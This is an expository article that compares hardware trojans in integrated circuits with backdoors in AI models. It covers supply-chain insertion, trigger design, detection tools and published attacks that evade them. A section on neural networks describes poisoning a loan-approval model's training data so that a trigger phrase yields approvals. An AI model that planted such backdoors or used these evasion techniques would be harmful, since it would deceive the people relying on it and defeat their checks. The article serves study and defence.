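# Hardware trojans in integrated circuits as an analogue for backdoors in AI models

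## Chip-making, model training and the meaning of trojan and backdoor

A hardware trojan is a malicious change that someone makes to an integrated circuit, or chip, during its design or manufacture and tries to hide. The chip still does its ordinary job, but it may also leak a secret key or stop working on a date the attacker chose. The machine-learning counterpart, a model backdoor, is a behaviour that someone plants in a neural network and that usually appears only on inputs they chose. In both cases the buyer receives a finished object, a sealed chip or a file of numbers, without having seen it made. What can examining that object establish about a change its maker wanted to hide?

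Much depends on how the object came about and who could touch it along the way.

### From specification to packaged chip

A chip begins as a specification, which sets out what the chip must do, how fast and on how much power. Engineers then write the design in a hardware description language such as Verilog or VHDL. The text looks like software, but it describes registers (small stores of bits) and the logic that moves data between them, so engineers call this stage the register-transfer level, or RTL. Most companies license some ready-made blocks from outside sellers, such as those for memory or a USB connection.

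A synthesis program turns the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a library of standard cells, which are ready-made small circuits such as inverters. The netlist doesn't specify where the cells go, so other software places them and routes the wires. The result is the layout file, a geometric drawing of each layer of the chip, usually in GDSII format. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023) follows a design through these forms and notes who holds it at each point. Some owners do everything up to the layout themselves. Others pass the code or the netlist to an external design house, which can then be the first outsider with full access. Most design houses also offer to add test circuitry, extra wiring that lets a tester reach the chip's internal state.

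The layout file then goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips from other companies' layouts. The foundry makes masks, plates that each carry the pattern of one layer, and uses light to print those patterns onto a silicon wafer. McKinsey Global Institute describes a process of hundreds of tightly controlled steps, with repeating cycles of printing, depositing, etching and polishing. Workers then test the wafer, cut it into individual chips, package them and check them again. Specialised assembly and testing firms often do this last part.

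| Stage | Form of the design | Who usually holds it | A malicious change at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Document | The chip's owner | An altered timing requirement |
| Hardware description | Code | The owner and sellers of ready-made blocks | A cipher's round counter that advances by two, which halves the rounds of encryption |
| Netlist | Gates and connections | The owner or a design house | A few extra gates that watch for one value |
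| Layout | Geometry of every layer | The owner or a design house, then the foundry | One standard cell in place of another |
| Masks and wafer | Plates, then silicon | The foundry | A narrower transistor that slows a critical path |
| Test and packaging | Chips | The foundry or an assembly firm | Omission of the test that would expose an earlier change |

Jain, Zhou and Guin (2021) point out in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection* that production tests take place at the foundry, so a dishonest foundry knows the test patterns and can design a trojan that stays inactive during testing.

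*Analysis of Hardware Manipulations in Distributed Manufacturing Processes*, a study commissioned by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), found that an attacker can add a trojan at almost every stage of development and production. The IHP, the institute that carried out the study, also hid additional chips under coils and capacitors on a laptop's mainboard. They were barely visible under a microscope or even on X-ray, according to idw's *Threat from Hardware Trojans* (2024). The BSI counts such additions to a circuit board as hardware trojans, although many chip researchers use the term only for changes to the chip itself. Attackers have the opportunity to make both kinds of change because many parties handle the work.

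### Why designers gave up their factories

Many chip companies outsource manufacturing, mainly because it is so expensive. A new factory for the most advanced chips can cost more than $30 billion, according to Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance* (2026). Fabrication takes nearly two-thirds of the industry's capital spending, based on figures in OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain*, while design needs comparatively little equipment and yields about half of the value added. A company can therefore do well by designing chips and paying another company to make them. Such companies are called fabless ("fab" is short for fabrication plant), and they earned 47% of the world's chip revenue in 2025. Some firms still design, make and package their own chips, but even they sometimes outsource part of the work.

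The Taiwanese company TSMC began the business of making only other firms' chips in 1987. In 2025 it manufactured 12,682 products for 534 customers, and Yole Group estimates its share of the open foundry market at 68%. Only three companies in the world make leading-edge chips. An OECD survey of factory capacity for chips of all kinds found that ten manufacturers have about half of it and that nearly 90% is in five economies. The survey also found that factories are poor substitutes for one another, since a plant set up for power chips cannot make advanced processors. A designer that distrusts its foundry may therefore have no other foundry to use. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned about this dependence in 2005.

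TSMC sells no chips under its own name, which its *2024 Annual Report* presents as a guarantee that it never competes with its customers. This removes one commercial motive for the company to tamper with their chips, but it does little to rule out tampering by a bribed engineer or by an intruder in the system through which customers submit their files. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) consider these attackers in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* and conclude that one person with access to the files is enough to insert a trojan. That person alters the layout, and ordinary production then builds the alteration into the silicon, where no software update can remove it.

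### Trigger and payload

A hypothetical chip controls a door. It reads a 32-bit code from a keypad, compares it with a stored code and, if the two match, sets a wire called "open" to 1. Somebody at the foundry then adds a second comparison, using a few dozen extra gates that take the same 32 input wires and output 1 for exactly one value. An OR gate passes that 1 to "open".

The arrival of that value is the trigger, the condition that switches the hidden function on. The payload is what the hidden function then does, which here is to unlock the door. Jain and colleagues draw the simplest kind of trojan in much the same way, with an AND gate to detect the trigger and an OR gate to deliver the payload.

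There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible codes. A tester who tries a million of them at random has roughly a 1 in 4,300 chance of hitting the extra one. The attacker can reduce that chance by adding a counter after the comparison, so that the door opens only when the extra code arrives three times in a row. Three random codes then have a 1 in 2⁹⁶ chance of opening it. The attacker can also choose where to put the circuit. *TrojanLoC* (2025), which presents a tool for locating trojans in hardware description code, observes that trigger and payload often sit in small modules where signals seldom change, because simulation and testing exercise them least.

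### How trojans differ

Some trojans have no trigger. A 2010 taxonomy sorts trojans by five attributes: the stage at which they are inserted, the level of detail at which the change occurs (from whole modules down to single wires), how they are activated, their effect, and their location on the chip.

The stage at which a trojan is inserted determines where evidence of it could be found. A trojan in the hardware description code passes into the netlist, the layout and the silicon, so an inspector could in principle find it in any of them. A trojan added by changing the masks does not appear in any design file, only in the physical chip.

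A trojan is either always on or turned on by an event. The event may occur inside the chip, such as a counter reaching a preset time (a "time bomb") or the temperature passing 55°C. It may also come from outside, such as a phrase typed on a keyboard or data from a neighbouring component. Once on, the trojan may stay on permanently or turn off after a while.

The taxonomy lists four kinds of effect a trojan can have. It can change what the chip does, for instance by making an error checker accept faulty data. It can degrade performance, perhaps with unnecessary circuitry that drains the battery. It can also leak information or deny service, either temporarily or by destroying the device. *TrojanLoC* still sorts trojans into nearly the same four types.

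A 2008 student competition shows some of the variety in hardware trojans. The Polytechnic Institute of New York University sent entrants an FPGA, a chip whose logic the buyer configures after manufacture, and the code for an encryption device. It asked them to hide trojans that ordinary testing would miss. Of the trojans submitted, 59% responded to user input, 34% were always on and 4% were time bombs. Half changed the device's behaviour, 36% only leaked information and 14% denied service. One entry leaked the encryption key as heat by making the device use extra power to signal a 1 and ordinary power to signal a 0. Slow leaks like this need no trigger, and the encrypted text can stay correct throughout, so a tester who checks only the outputs can miss them.

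These percentages reflect what students thought of when they had the source code. They don't show what a foundry employee would do with a layout file, let alone how common trojans are. Sisejkovic and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had reported a hardware trojan in the wild, so the field has based its categories almost entirely on trojans it made itself.

### How a training run produces weights

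A neural network is a long calculation that takes an input such as a text or an image as numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and repeats this through many layers. Developers write the code that fixes the layers and the order of operations, but nobody writes the weights, which normally start as random values. A training run feeds in examples from a dataset, compares each output with the desired one and computes the loss *L*, a number that grows with the error. For each weight *w*, the program works out how *L* would change if *w* rose slightly, then moves *w* a small step in the direction that lowers *L*. In symbols, *w* becomes *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η sets the size of the step. After many such steps the loss is low, and the resulting weights are the finished product. Developers usually pre-train a large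 language model on a vast body of unlabelled data, then fine-tune it on a smaller set for particular tasks. A different organisation may well do the fine-tuning.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists a model's training data, data labels, code and weights as things an attacker might control.

Suppose a lender trains a network to read loan applications and mark each one "approve" or "refuse". A contractor who supplies some of the data adds 200 applications that should be refused, but all of them contain the phrase "violet harbour" and are labelled "approve". Training lowers the loss on these examples along with all the others. If the attack works, the trained network approves almost any application that contains the phrase and treats the rest as the lender expects. The phrase is the trigger, and the undeserved approval is the payload. The lender would not find "violet harbour" anywhere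 in the program code, because the association exists only in the contractor's data and in the network's weights.

NIST's glossary gives the example of a small square of white pixels that makes a network assign an image whatever label the attacker picked. The glossary's definition also requires the trigger to be rare in normal use, since a common one would spoil the network's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. The designer of the door chip picks one code out of four billion for the same reason.

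Both fields use the words "trojan" and "backdoor". NIST uses "trojan" for machine-learning models, and chip engineers use "backdoor" when a trojan gives someone unauthorised access to a system. It is simplest to use "hardware trojan" for the change to a chip and "model backdoor" for the behaviour in a network. Both terms imply intent, but a design error can create an equally serious vulnerability, and neither a chip's circuitry nor a model's weights contain a record of why a feature is there.

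### The golden reference

A search works much better when engineers have a golden reference, which is a trusted design or a chip they know to be good, to compare against. For the door chip, this could be the designer's own copy of the layout file, which an inspector would compare with microscope images of the silicon. It could also be another chip of the same type that analysts have confirmed to be clean. For the lender, it would be a version of the network from before the contractor's data went in.

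A reference chip known to be clean, called a golden model, is hard to obtain. Researchers who look for trojans through side channels, such as power use or timing, measure a suspect chip and compare the readings with those expected of a clean one. *Hardware Trojan Detection & Prevention*, a University of Florida research group's page, notes that most such methods assume a golden model exists, while little work has discussed how to obtain it. The group suggests taking chips apart until some prove clean. Jain and colleagues note that this kind of reverse engineering gives high confidence but leaves the chip unusable, so analysts must infer from the chips they destroy whether the remaining ones are clean.

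A layout file avoids that difficulty but can expose only changes made after the file was complete. If the seller of a ready-made block had put the second comparison into the door chip's code, the layout would contain it too, and a chip that matched its layout would still open the door for the wrong person. Dorschel and colleagues explicitly assume that the design is clean when it leaves the design house, so they do not consider disloyal staff, subverted design software or malicious blocks from outside sellers.

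## A hidden way into a processor, added by its designer

The assumption that a design is clean when it leaves the design house fails if one of the designers is the attacker. *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (King, Tucek and colleagues, 2008) showed how much such a person could do to a general-purpose processor. The team, at the University of Illinois, added a little logic to the public source code of the Leon3 processor and loaded the result onto an FPGA, where it ran Linux.

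Earlier experimental trojans did one job each. A group at IBM, for example, had simulated a 406-gate trojan that could only make an encryption circuit leak its key. King and colleagues instead built two hardware footholds and left the rest of the attack to software, which an attacker could write or change later.

The first switches off memory protection, which normally stops ordinary programs from reading or changing the operating system's memory. The added logic checks the data passing through the processor for a specific sequence of bytes. Once that sequence arrives, the processor stops enforcing the protection. A program with no special rights can then find the operating system's record of who is running it and change the entry to the machine's administrator. The attacker must first get a program onto the machine.

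The second foothold, which the team called shadow mode, removes that requirement. Its trigger arrives in an unsolicited network packet. The operating system has to read the packet before discarding it, which brings its bytes into the processor. The added logic detects the trigger and stores the rest of the packet as a hidden program in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, where other software can't see it. In the demonstration, the hidden program waited for a login with a password the attacker had chosen, opened the account the attacker requested and then removed itself. King and colleagues also wrote a hidden program that collects users' passwords and sends them out over the network, but they tested that one only in a simulator.

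The unmodified processor had 1,787,958 logic gates. The first foothold added 959 (0.05%) and the second 1,341 (0.08%), and neither added more than 117 lines to a design of about 11,000. Neither lowered the processor's clock speed. Shadow mode takes some cache away from other programs, which ran 13% slower when the hidden program was always active and 1.34% slower when it was active only around the login. An attacker who already knew the real password and stole the same file caused a slowdown of 1.32%, so nearly all of the 1.34% came from the theft itself. Leon3 is a small processor, and the same additions would be a smaller fraction of a large one.

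### The "if and only if" problem

Because this trojan is in the source code, it is also in the layout file and any chip made from it, so neither the file nor a second chip can serve as a golden reference. An analyst could still take a chip apart and recover its whole circuit diagram, but would have no clean diagram to compare it with. King and colleagues estimate that recovering the diagram takes up to a week's work and costs up to $250,000 per chip.

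That leaves only the specification to check the chip against, and engineers mostly use it to find missing functions. DARPA's *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (2008), which describes the Pentagon research agency's TRUST program, calls this the "if and only if" problem. The door chip from the previous section should open if and only if it receives the right code. A tester can confirm the "if" by entering the right code, but confirming the "only if" requires entering every wrong one. Commercial design tools check that a chip has every function in the specification, but they generally don't look for added ones. A patient tester could try all 4.3 billion codes on a keypad, but couldn't try every internal state of even a modest processor, which has at least 2⁶⁵⁵⁸⁷² of them.

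DARPA lists several things that make the problem worse. The design tools are proprietary programs with many millions of lines of code, and some must contact their vendor's computers to work. Running the same design through different vendors' tools and comparing the results may expose a corrupted tool, but it won't expose a trojan already in the source code, because uncorrupted tools will all reproduce it. Blocks bought from outside sellers also often contain functions labelled "unused", so an extra function is not suspicious in itself.

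Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a circuit meets its specification on every possible input, solves both halves of the problem in principle. But it requires a complete specification, which may not exist, and the computation becomes unmanageable for a whole processor. Researchers therefore looked for a less demanding method, based on finding some feature that trojans have and ordinary circuitry lacks.

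### Logic that does nothing during tests

Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010), in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, based their detection method on the attacker's need for secrecy. A trojan that affected the outputs during testing would be noticed, so it has to stay inactive until testing is over, whereas good tests should make ordinary logic affect the outputs.

Hicks and colleagues' method, unused-circuit identification, compares values along the wires during the tests. They rejected the simpler method of listing the lines of code that never run, because an attacker can write a trojan in which every line runs in some test but the harmful combination never occurs. In the door chip, the legitimate comparison sends its result through an OR gate to the wire "open". Unless a tester happens to enter the attacker's code, the values before and after the gate are always the same, so replacing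 the gate with a wire would not change any test result. The algorithm takes every pair of signals *s* and *t* where *t* depends on *s*, and flags the logic between them if *s* = *t* in every test, after allowing for delays.

The same team built BlueChip, a system that automatically replaces each flagged piece of logic with a direct connection. It also adds a check that alerts the software whenever the removed logic would have changed the output. The software then computes the result of the current instruction another way. If BlueChip removes harmless logic, programs run slightly slower but still correctly.

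Hicks and colleagues tested BlueChip on three trojans in a Leon3 processor, two of which closely resembled the 2008 footholds. BlueChip stopped all three, but after one of them the processor got stuck and could not resume normal work. The benchmark programs ran about 1.7% slower on average. The table shows how many signal pairs were under suspicion as the team added tests.

| Trojan | Pairs before testing | After Leon3's own tests | After adding certification tests | After adding custom tests | Final pairs that belong to the trojan |
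|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege escalation | 3,046 | 103 | 87 | 39 | 1 |
| Memory redirection | 3,098 | 110 | 94 | 46 | 8 |
| Shadow mode | 3,051 | 103 | 87 | 39 | 1 |

In each case 38 of the remaining pairs were false alarms, a rate of a little over 1%. An engineer could review a list that short by hand. However, the analysis covered only the processor's central pipeline, and the team had written the trojans without trying to evade this method.

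A year later Hicks and Samuel King, who had worked on both earlier projects, helped to break it. For *Defeating UCI*, Sturton, Hicks and colleagues had a computer generate very small circuits and keep those that contained a hidden function, behaved normally without the trigger and were not flagged by the algorithm. It found 2,317, the smallest of which used two gates. One behaves exactly like an AND gate until its trigger arrives. In these circuits the hidden function shares its gates with the ordinary one, so every gate does some ordinary work during the tests, and no two connected wires always carry the same value. Unused-circuit identification treats activity during testing as evidence that a circuit is harmless, so an attacker can evade it by making the malicious circuit active during the tests.

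Sturton and colleagues then put a trojan of this kind into the Leon3, replacing 7 lines of code with 19. Any program that executes one particular instruction twice in a row enters supervisor mode, the level of privilege reserved for the operating system. The altered processor passed the official certification tests for SPARC, the standard that Leon3 follows. Unused-circuit identification flagged the trojan at first, because the trigger instruction didn't occur in Leon3's own test set and the wires that detected it never changed. The flags disappeared after the researchers added one use of the instruction to the tests. They believe an attacker would have picked an instruction that the tests already contained. This seems right, since they assumed the attacker knew the tests, but the attack as first built would have failed.

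The episode also showed that adding tests can weaken the method. Each new test can clear suspicious pairs of signals but never add any, and it may clear pairs that belong to the trojan along with harmless ones. The memory-redirection trojan in the table began with 54 suspicious pairs, and Leon3's own tests cleared all but 8 of them. More tests also give the trojan more chances to activate during testing, but a long enough trigger makes that chance negligible.

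Sturton and colleagues tried several repairs to the detector, such as breaking the design down into simpler gates before the analysis, and found a circuit that defeated each one. They argue that the difficulty is general, because a detector that relies on tests alone to define correct behaviour has an incomplete specification. They identify one realistic defence, which is to formally verify just the logic that controls entry to supervisor mode. That logic is small enough to verify, and doing so would have caught their trojan. However, the defender has to know in advance which parts of the chip to verify.

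### Inputs that hardly ever matter

A group at Columbia University avoided the dependence on tests altogether. Its tool FANCI, published in 2013, examines the logic itself and looks for inputs that almost never affect the result. For an input *w*₁ and an output *w*₂, it computes a control value:

control value = (rows of the truth table in which changing *w*₁ changes *w*₂) ÷ (all rows)

A truth table lists the output for every combination of inputs. In a two-input AND gate, changing one input changes the output in half the rows. In the door chip, changing one of the 32 input bits to the attacker's comparison changes the output only if the other 31 already match the secret code. That happens in 2 rows out of 2³², so that bit's control value is about one in two billion. Full tables are too large to write out, so FANCI estimates the values from a sample of rows. It then combines the values for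 each wire, for example by averaging them, and flags the wires that score below a threshold.

The door chip's legitimate code comparison would score just as low, because a lock is supposed to reject almost every code. FANCI finds logic that rarely affects the output, and a person still has to decide whether that logic belongs in the chip.

FANCI did well at first, flagging every trojan in Trust-Hub, the field's standard collection of examples. Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues describe a further test in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*, a 2013 contest in which FANCI's inventors acted as the blue team. Red teams from several continents submitted their own designs, each containing one trojan, and some designs came without source code or a specification. The blue team had about three days to examine all the designs and spent roughly an hour on manual analysis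 of each. It caught all the trojans with rare triggers, including one that waited for a 66-bit code.

FANCI missed most of the trojans that were active often. One of these was switched on by the chip's reset signal, another during half of every clock cycle. FANCI ignores such trojans by design because their inputs often affect their outputs, and its inventors expect ordinary testing to find them. The contest gives some reason to doubt that, because hurried testers may pay little attention to reset and clock signals. One team also combined a frequent trigger with a design that had a register between almost every pair of important gates. FANCI stopped its analysis at each register, so it analyzed this design only in fragments. The blue team could tell at a glance that something was wrong but had trouble working out what the trojan did.

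*DeTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and Xu, 2014) systematically used that limit. Its method redesigns an existing trojan's trigger and leaves the payload unchanged. It splits a long comparison into small ones spread over several clock cycles, with registers holding the intermediate results. The full condition is as rare as before, but no single block of logic contains a rare condition. In a 64-bit comparison, a trigger input has a control value of at most 1/2⁶³, while in a four-bit comparison it can be as high as 1/8, similar to the values in ordinary circuitry.

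Zhang and colleagues put such trojans, each of fewer than 200 gates, into five circuits. The trojans' signals scored around 0.1, well above the threshold of 0.001 that FANCI's inventors had suggested. When the threshold was raised until FANCI detected the trojans, it also flagged between 31% and 44% of the harmless signals. The worst case was OpenRISC, a processor of 143,172 gates with a 184-gate trojan, where FANCI would save engineers little work because they would still have to inspect almost half of the processor.

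DeTrust also defeated the test-based methods. One of these, VeriTrust, an earlier tool from the same research group, flags inputs that are redundant in every situation tested. DeTrust mixes the trigger with the chip's normal logic so that each input affects some legitimate function. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt ten known trojans this way and ran twelve test programs on them. No trojan went off, and neither VeriTrust nor unused-circuit identification flagged any part of one. Both methods caught some of the trojans when the researchers used only two or three test programs, but they also produced far more false alarms than with all twelve.

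FANCI could in theory follow logic across registers, but the defender doesn't know how many clock cycles a trigger spans, and the work grows exponentially with the number of cycles. The false alarms would also return, because over long stretches of logic many legitimate inputs have tiny control values too. Zhang and colleagues found no easy fix and recommended concentrating on the parts of a chip that matter most, such as its encryption unit, much as Sturton and colleagues had done. They also noticed that FANCI can help the attacker. Because it needs no secret tests, a dishonest designer can run it on a trojan before delivery and keep revising until it flags nothing.

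In both rounds of this contest, the attackers knew exactly which detector they had to evade. The early results on standard examples suggest that many less informed attackers would be caught, so the detectors are worth running. But a clean result is only weak evidence against a trojan if the designer knows the published detection methods.

### Keeping the trigger from arriving

Adam Waksman and Simha Sethumadhavan, two of FANCI's inventors, had already proposed a different approach in 2011, which was to leave the trojan in place and try to keep its trigger from ever reaching it.

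Suppose that a memory block from an outside seller contains a trojan that is triggered by a particular 32-bit value. Trusted logic in front of the block combines each value *x* with a random number *r* using XOR, which restores the original when applied twice. The block stores the scrambled value, and trusted logic applies *r* again when the value comes back, so the memory works as usual. If an attacker sends the trigger value, the chance that it reaches the trojan unchanged is about one in four billion. Arithmetic units need more care because trusted logic must be able to recover the correct answer from a calculation on scrambled values. For instance, a circuit that squares numbers could receive *rx* in place of *x*, and trusted logic would divide the answer by *r*².

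If a trojan instead waits for a series of events, the surrounding logic can change their order or insert dummy events. A time bomb needs no input, so Waksman and Sethumadhavan proposed briefly cutting the power to each unit at intervals shorter than the period for which engineers had tested it. This resets the trojan's counter before it can pass the values covered by the tests. They measured an average slowdown of less than 1% on standard benchmark programs. These measures also make the design more complex, since every protected block needs extra logic around it, and that logic has to come from someone trustworthy.

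Scrambling leaves a serious gap in control logic. A memory block can store a scrambled number, but the part of a processor that carries out instructions has to receive the real instruction. Zhang and colleagues accept that scrambling works for units that compute, but conclude that it would not disable a DeTrust trojan in control logic. The trojan that opens supervisor mode after a repeated instruction is in this part of the processor. Scrambling also does not stop trojans that are always on, because they have no trigger to disrupt, or those that respond to a physical condition such as temperature.

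A buyer could instead run several chips side by side and compare their answers, as long as the chips didn't all come from the same compromised design. King and colleagues considered this in 2008 and cited a proof that a system needs 3*m* + 1 chips to cope with *m* malicious ones. Protecting against one malicious chip would therefore take four, which they thought might be too expensive and use too much power and space on the circuit board.

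## Trojans added at the factory and why electrical tests miss them

A dishonest foundry is more constrained than a dishonest designer. It receives a finished layout, so it has to work out what the wires do, and it can't enlarge the chip or move parts that are already in place. The defender is also better off, because the designer still holds a clean layout to compare with the silicon. But that comparison destroys the chips, so most buyers would rather test a chip electrically, by checking its outputs or by measuring its power use and timing while it runs.

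### How long it takes to find a trigger

Suppose a trojan activates only on one particular 64-bit value. There are 2⁶⁴ such values, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so a tester who tries a billion a second needs about 585 years to try them all, and half that on average to find the right one. A million machines working in parallel would finish in about five hours, so a rich and determined tester who knows which 64 wires to drive could find the value. But if the trojan requires two such values in a row, there are 2¹²⁸ cases, and the same million machines would need about 10¹⁶ years. To add this requirement, the attacker needs only a second comparison and one bit of memory to record that the first value has arrived.

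An attacker can also build the trigger from wires inside the chip that seldom change, rather than from an input value. If eight such wires vary independently and each holds its rarer value in one clock cycle out of a thousand, all eight do so together once in 10²⁴ cycles on average. A chip running at a billion cycles a second would take about 32 million years on average to reach that state.

Factory tests look for manufacturing defects, such as a wire stuck at 0. Test software calculates a set of inputs that exercises the gates in the designer's netlist. Gates that the foundry added aren't in the netlist, so the software doesn't choose any inputs to test them.

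Testers can use a scan chain, which links a chip's flip-flops, the circuits that each store one bit. It lets them load any combination of bits directly and read out the logic's response, without needing a long sequence of inputs to bring the chip into a given state. But Jain and colleagues point out that an attacker will leave the trojan's own flip-flops out of the chain, so the tester can't load the count that would trigger the trojan.

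### A random number generator with guessable output

Some trojans are always on, so they have no trigger to find. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) presented one that also adds no circuitry to the chip, and an extended version (2014) described it more fully.

A transistor's behaviour depends on dopants, small amounts of other elements that the factory adds to the silicon. One type of dopant supplies negative charge carriers and the other supplies positive ones. In an inverter, one transistor connects the output to the supply voltage, which stands for 1, and another connects it to ground, which stands for 0. The attacker puts the wrong type of dopant into parts of both transistors. The first becomes a permanent connection to the supply and the second loses its connection to ground, so the inverter outputs 1 whatever its input. The wiring still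 matches the layout. Becker and colleagues expected microscope inspection to miss the change, although later imaging work revealed it.

They applied the idea to a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Encryption software uses such numbers as secret keys, so anyone who can guess the numbers can read the messages. In this design, a physical noise source supplies unpredictable bits, which the circuit uses to refresh two 128-bit registers, *K* and *c*. The output is

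*r* = AES*ₖ*(*c*)

which means that the circuit encrypts *c* with the standard cipher AES, using *K* as the key. An outsider who knows neither register has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of guessing *r*.

The trojan fixes all 128 bits of *K* and all but *n* bits of *c* at values the attacker chose, so the output depends on only *n* random bits. Becker and colleagues tested *n* = 32, which leaves about 4.3 billion possible outputs. A computer that tries a billion a second would go through them in about four seconds. Fixing the other 224 bits means altering 224 flip-flops, and the attacker changes four of the 32 transistors in each.

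A functional test normally compares an output with the right answer, but a random number has no right answer. Testers can only check whether the numbers look random, and AES output looks random even when the inputs differ in just a few bits. At *n* = 32, the weakened generator passed every test in NIST's suite for random numbers.

The generator also tests itself each time it powers up. It replaces the noise source with a known stream of bits and compares a 32-bit checksum of four outputs with the correct value. With *K* and most of *c* fixed, the outputs are wrong, but any wrong set of outputs has a 1 in 2³² chance of producing the right checksum. The attacker can therefore simulate a few billion choices of constants and keep one that works. The self-test still catches ordinary manufacturing defects, so its record looks normal. Intel left scan chains and other test ports out of the generator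 because an intruder could use them to get at the secret numbers, so a trojan that passes the self-test passes all the functional testing the generator gets.

This part of the attack looks repairable, because the checksum is only 32 bits long and the foundry can predict the test. *Keyed Logic BIST for Trojan Detection in SoC* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2014) proposed a self-test that depends on a key. A foundry that doesn't know the key when it makes the chip can't choose constants to match the checksum. But a better self-test would not detect a second trojan that Becker and colleagues designed, because it never produces a wrong output.

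Becker and colleagues put the trojan in part of an AES circuit built to keep its power use from revealing the key. By changing the dopants in two gates, they made one logic element use about 121 femtojoules for one combination of inputs, compared with 68 in the clean version. All the element's outputs stay correct. Someone who measures the chip's power use and knows where to look can recover the key, but the common power-analysis attacks that the team tried worked no better than before. These results come from simulations without measurement noise, so a real attack would need more measurements.

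### A trigger that stores charge

A dopant trojan can only alter existing circuits, which makes an elaborate trigger hard to build. An attacker who wants to take over a processor on command usually needs a counter or some other memory, which takes space. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) introduced a way to count with almost no circuitry.

Their trigger is a capacitor, a component that stores charge, attached to a wire in the processor. Each time the wire switches from 0 to 1 and back, a small capacitor fills from the power supply and shares its charge with a larger one. The voltage on the larger capacitor rises by

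Δ*V* = *C*₁ × (*V*_supply − *V*₀) ÷ (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

where *C*₁ is the small capacitor, *C*₂ the large one and *V*₀ the voltage already on the large one. Charge also leaks away all the time. If the wire switches only now and then, the voltage stays near zero. If it switches fast enough for long enough, the voltage crosses a threshold and the trojan fires. When the switching stops, the leak resets the trigger within microseconds.

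The team built this into an OR1200, an open-source processor, and attached the capacitor to the wire that signals a division by zero. Normal programs rarely divide by zero, but an attacker's program can do it hundreds of times in a tight loop. The payload is one extra gate on the reset line of the flip-flop that records whether the processor is in supervisor mode. Once the trojan is triggered, the attacker's program has full control of the machine.

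The finished chip measured 2.1 mm². The trigger measured 6.4 by 2 micrometres, about 0.0006% of the chip's area and roughly the size of one standard cell. An ordinary digital version of the same trigger needed 91 cells and about 30 times the area. Standard cells usually fill only 60% to 70% of a layout because the wires need room, so a foundry can find empty space for a trigger this small. Finding space was still easy on this chip, where cells filled 80% of the layout.

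Yang and colleagues tested ten chips at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and the attack worked on every chip at every temperature. A variant with two capacitors, which fires only if a program alternates between two kinds of division, did too. When the team drove the trigger circuit directly at 120 million switches a second, it fired after 7 or 8 switches on average. At 11 million a second, two of the ten chips never fired. The capacitor leaks charge faster when hot, so the trigger then needs faster switching. An attacker could use this to build a trojan that works only in the cold, which a tester in a warm laboratory would be unlikely to find.

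Five benchmark programs, each representing a different kind of work, never set off either version, which suggests that everyday software won't expose the trojan. This is weaker evidence that a deliberate search would fail. A tester who knew of A2 could try to switch each quiet wire rapidly in turn. About 3% of the processor's wires were nearly inactive during one benchmark, so there would be far fewer than 2⁶⁴ possibilities to try. But the tester would have to write software that drives each of those wires fast enough and, for the two-capacitor version, find the right pair. They would also have to notice that the trojan had fired. Most programs run the same way in supervisor mode as in ordinary mode, so a test that checks only a program's results would still pass.

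Simulation doesn't help much either. Digital simulators treat each wire as 0 or 1, so they can't represent a partly charged capacitor. Analog simulators can model the charge, but simulating a whole processor for thousands of cycles would take too long, so the team had to manufacture the chip to find out whether the attack worked.

The capacitor in A2's trigger also defeats a promising way to find hidden counters, because it stores the count as charge instead of in flip-flops. Jain and colleagues describe shining an infrared laser through the back of a running chip to map every flip-flop that switches, then repeating the laser scan while feeding a pattern through the scan chain. Any flip-flop that appears only in the first map is outside the chain and therefore suspect.

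### Comparing a chip with known-good chips

A trojan that monitors for its trigger uses a little power even if the trigger never comes. *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues, 2007) proposes looking for this extra power use. The tester runs a fixed set of inputs on a few chips from a batch and records their power use, temperature or electromagnetic emission. Laboratory staff then take these chips apart to confirm that they contain no trojans. The recordings become the design's fingerprint, and the tester compares every remaining chip with it without damaging them.

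The difficulty is that no two clean chips are identical. Transistors vary slightly in size and doping from chip to chip, which engineers call process variation, and their power use varies with them. The power that a chip draws at time *t* is roughly

*P*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) + *v*(*t*) + *m*(*t*) + *h*(*t*)

where *p* is the typical consumption of the design, *v* is this chip's own deviation from it, *m* is measurement noise and *h* is the trojan's share, which is zero in a clean chip. Repeating the measurement a hundred times and averaging cuts *m* to a tenth. It does nothing to *v*, because the chip is the same each time. If clean chips differ by 5% in total power and a trojan adds 0.01%, nobody will find it by comparing totals, however good the instruments.

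Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked at how power use varies over time. A chip with slightly leaky transistors tends to draw more power throughout the recording, while a trojan adds a little at particular moments. A statistical procedure called the Karhunen–Loève transform finds the few patterns that account for most of the differences between clean chips. After the tester removes those patterns, the remaining variation is much smaller, and a trojan may stand out against it.

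The group tried this in simulations of circuits for RSA, a widely used encryption method, with trojans ranging from 1.4% to 0.01% of the circuit's size. They reported that the method can detect trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the main circuit. Even so, 0.01% of a chip with a hundred million transistors is 10,000 transistors, enough for about 2,500 simple gates. That is nearly twice as many as King and colleagues needed for the hidden program in shadow mode. Agrawal and colleagues called their results preliminary and wrote that finding smaller trojans in chips of that size would require engineers to design the chips differently.

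A2 is well below the limit. In simulation, the version that uses more power draws 0.5 microwatts when an attack program switches the wire as fast as it can, and almost nothing otherwise. The processor used between 16 and 24 milliwatts on the benchmark programs, and repeated readings for the same program varied by up to 3 microwatts in either direction. Even at full activity, the trojan draws less power than the uncertainty in the measurement, and differences between chips would add to that uncertainty.

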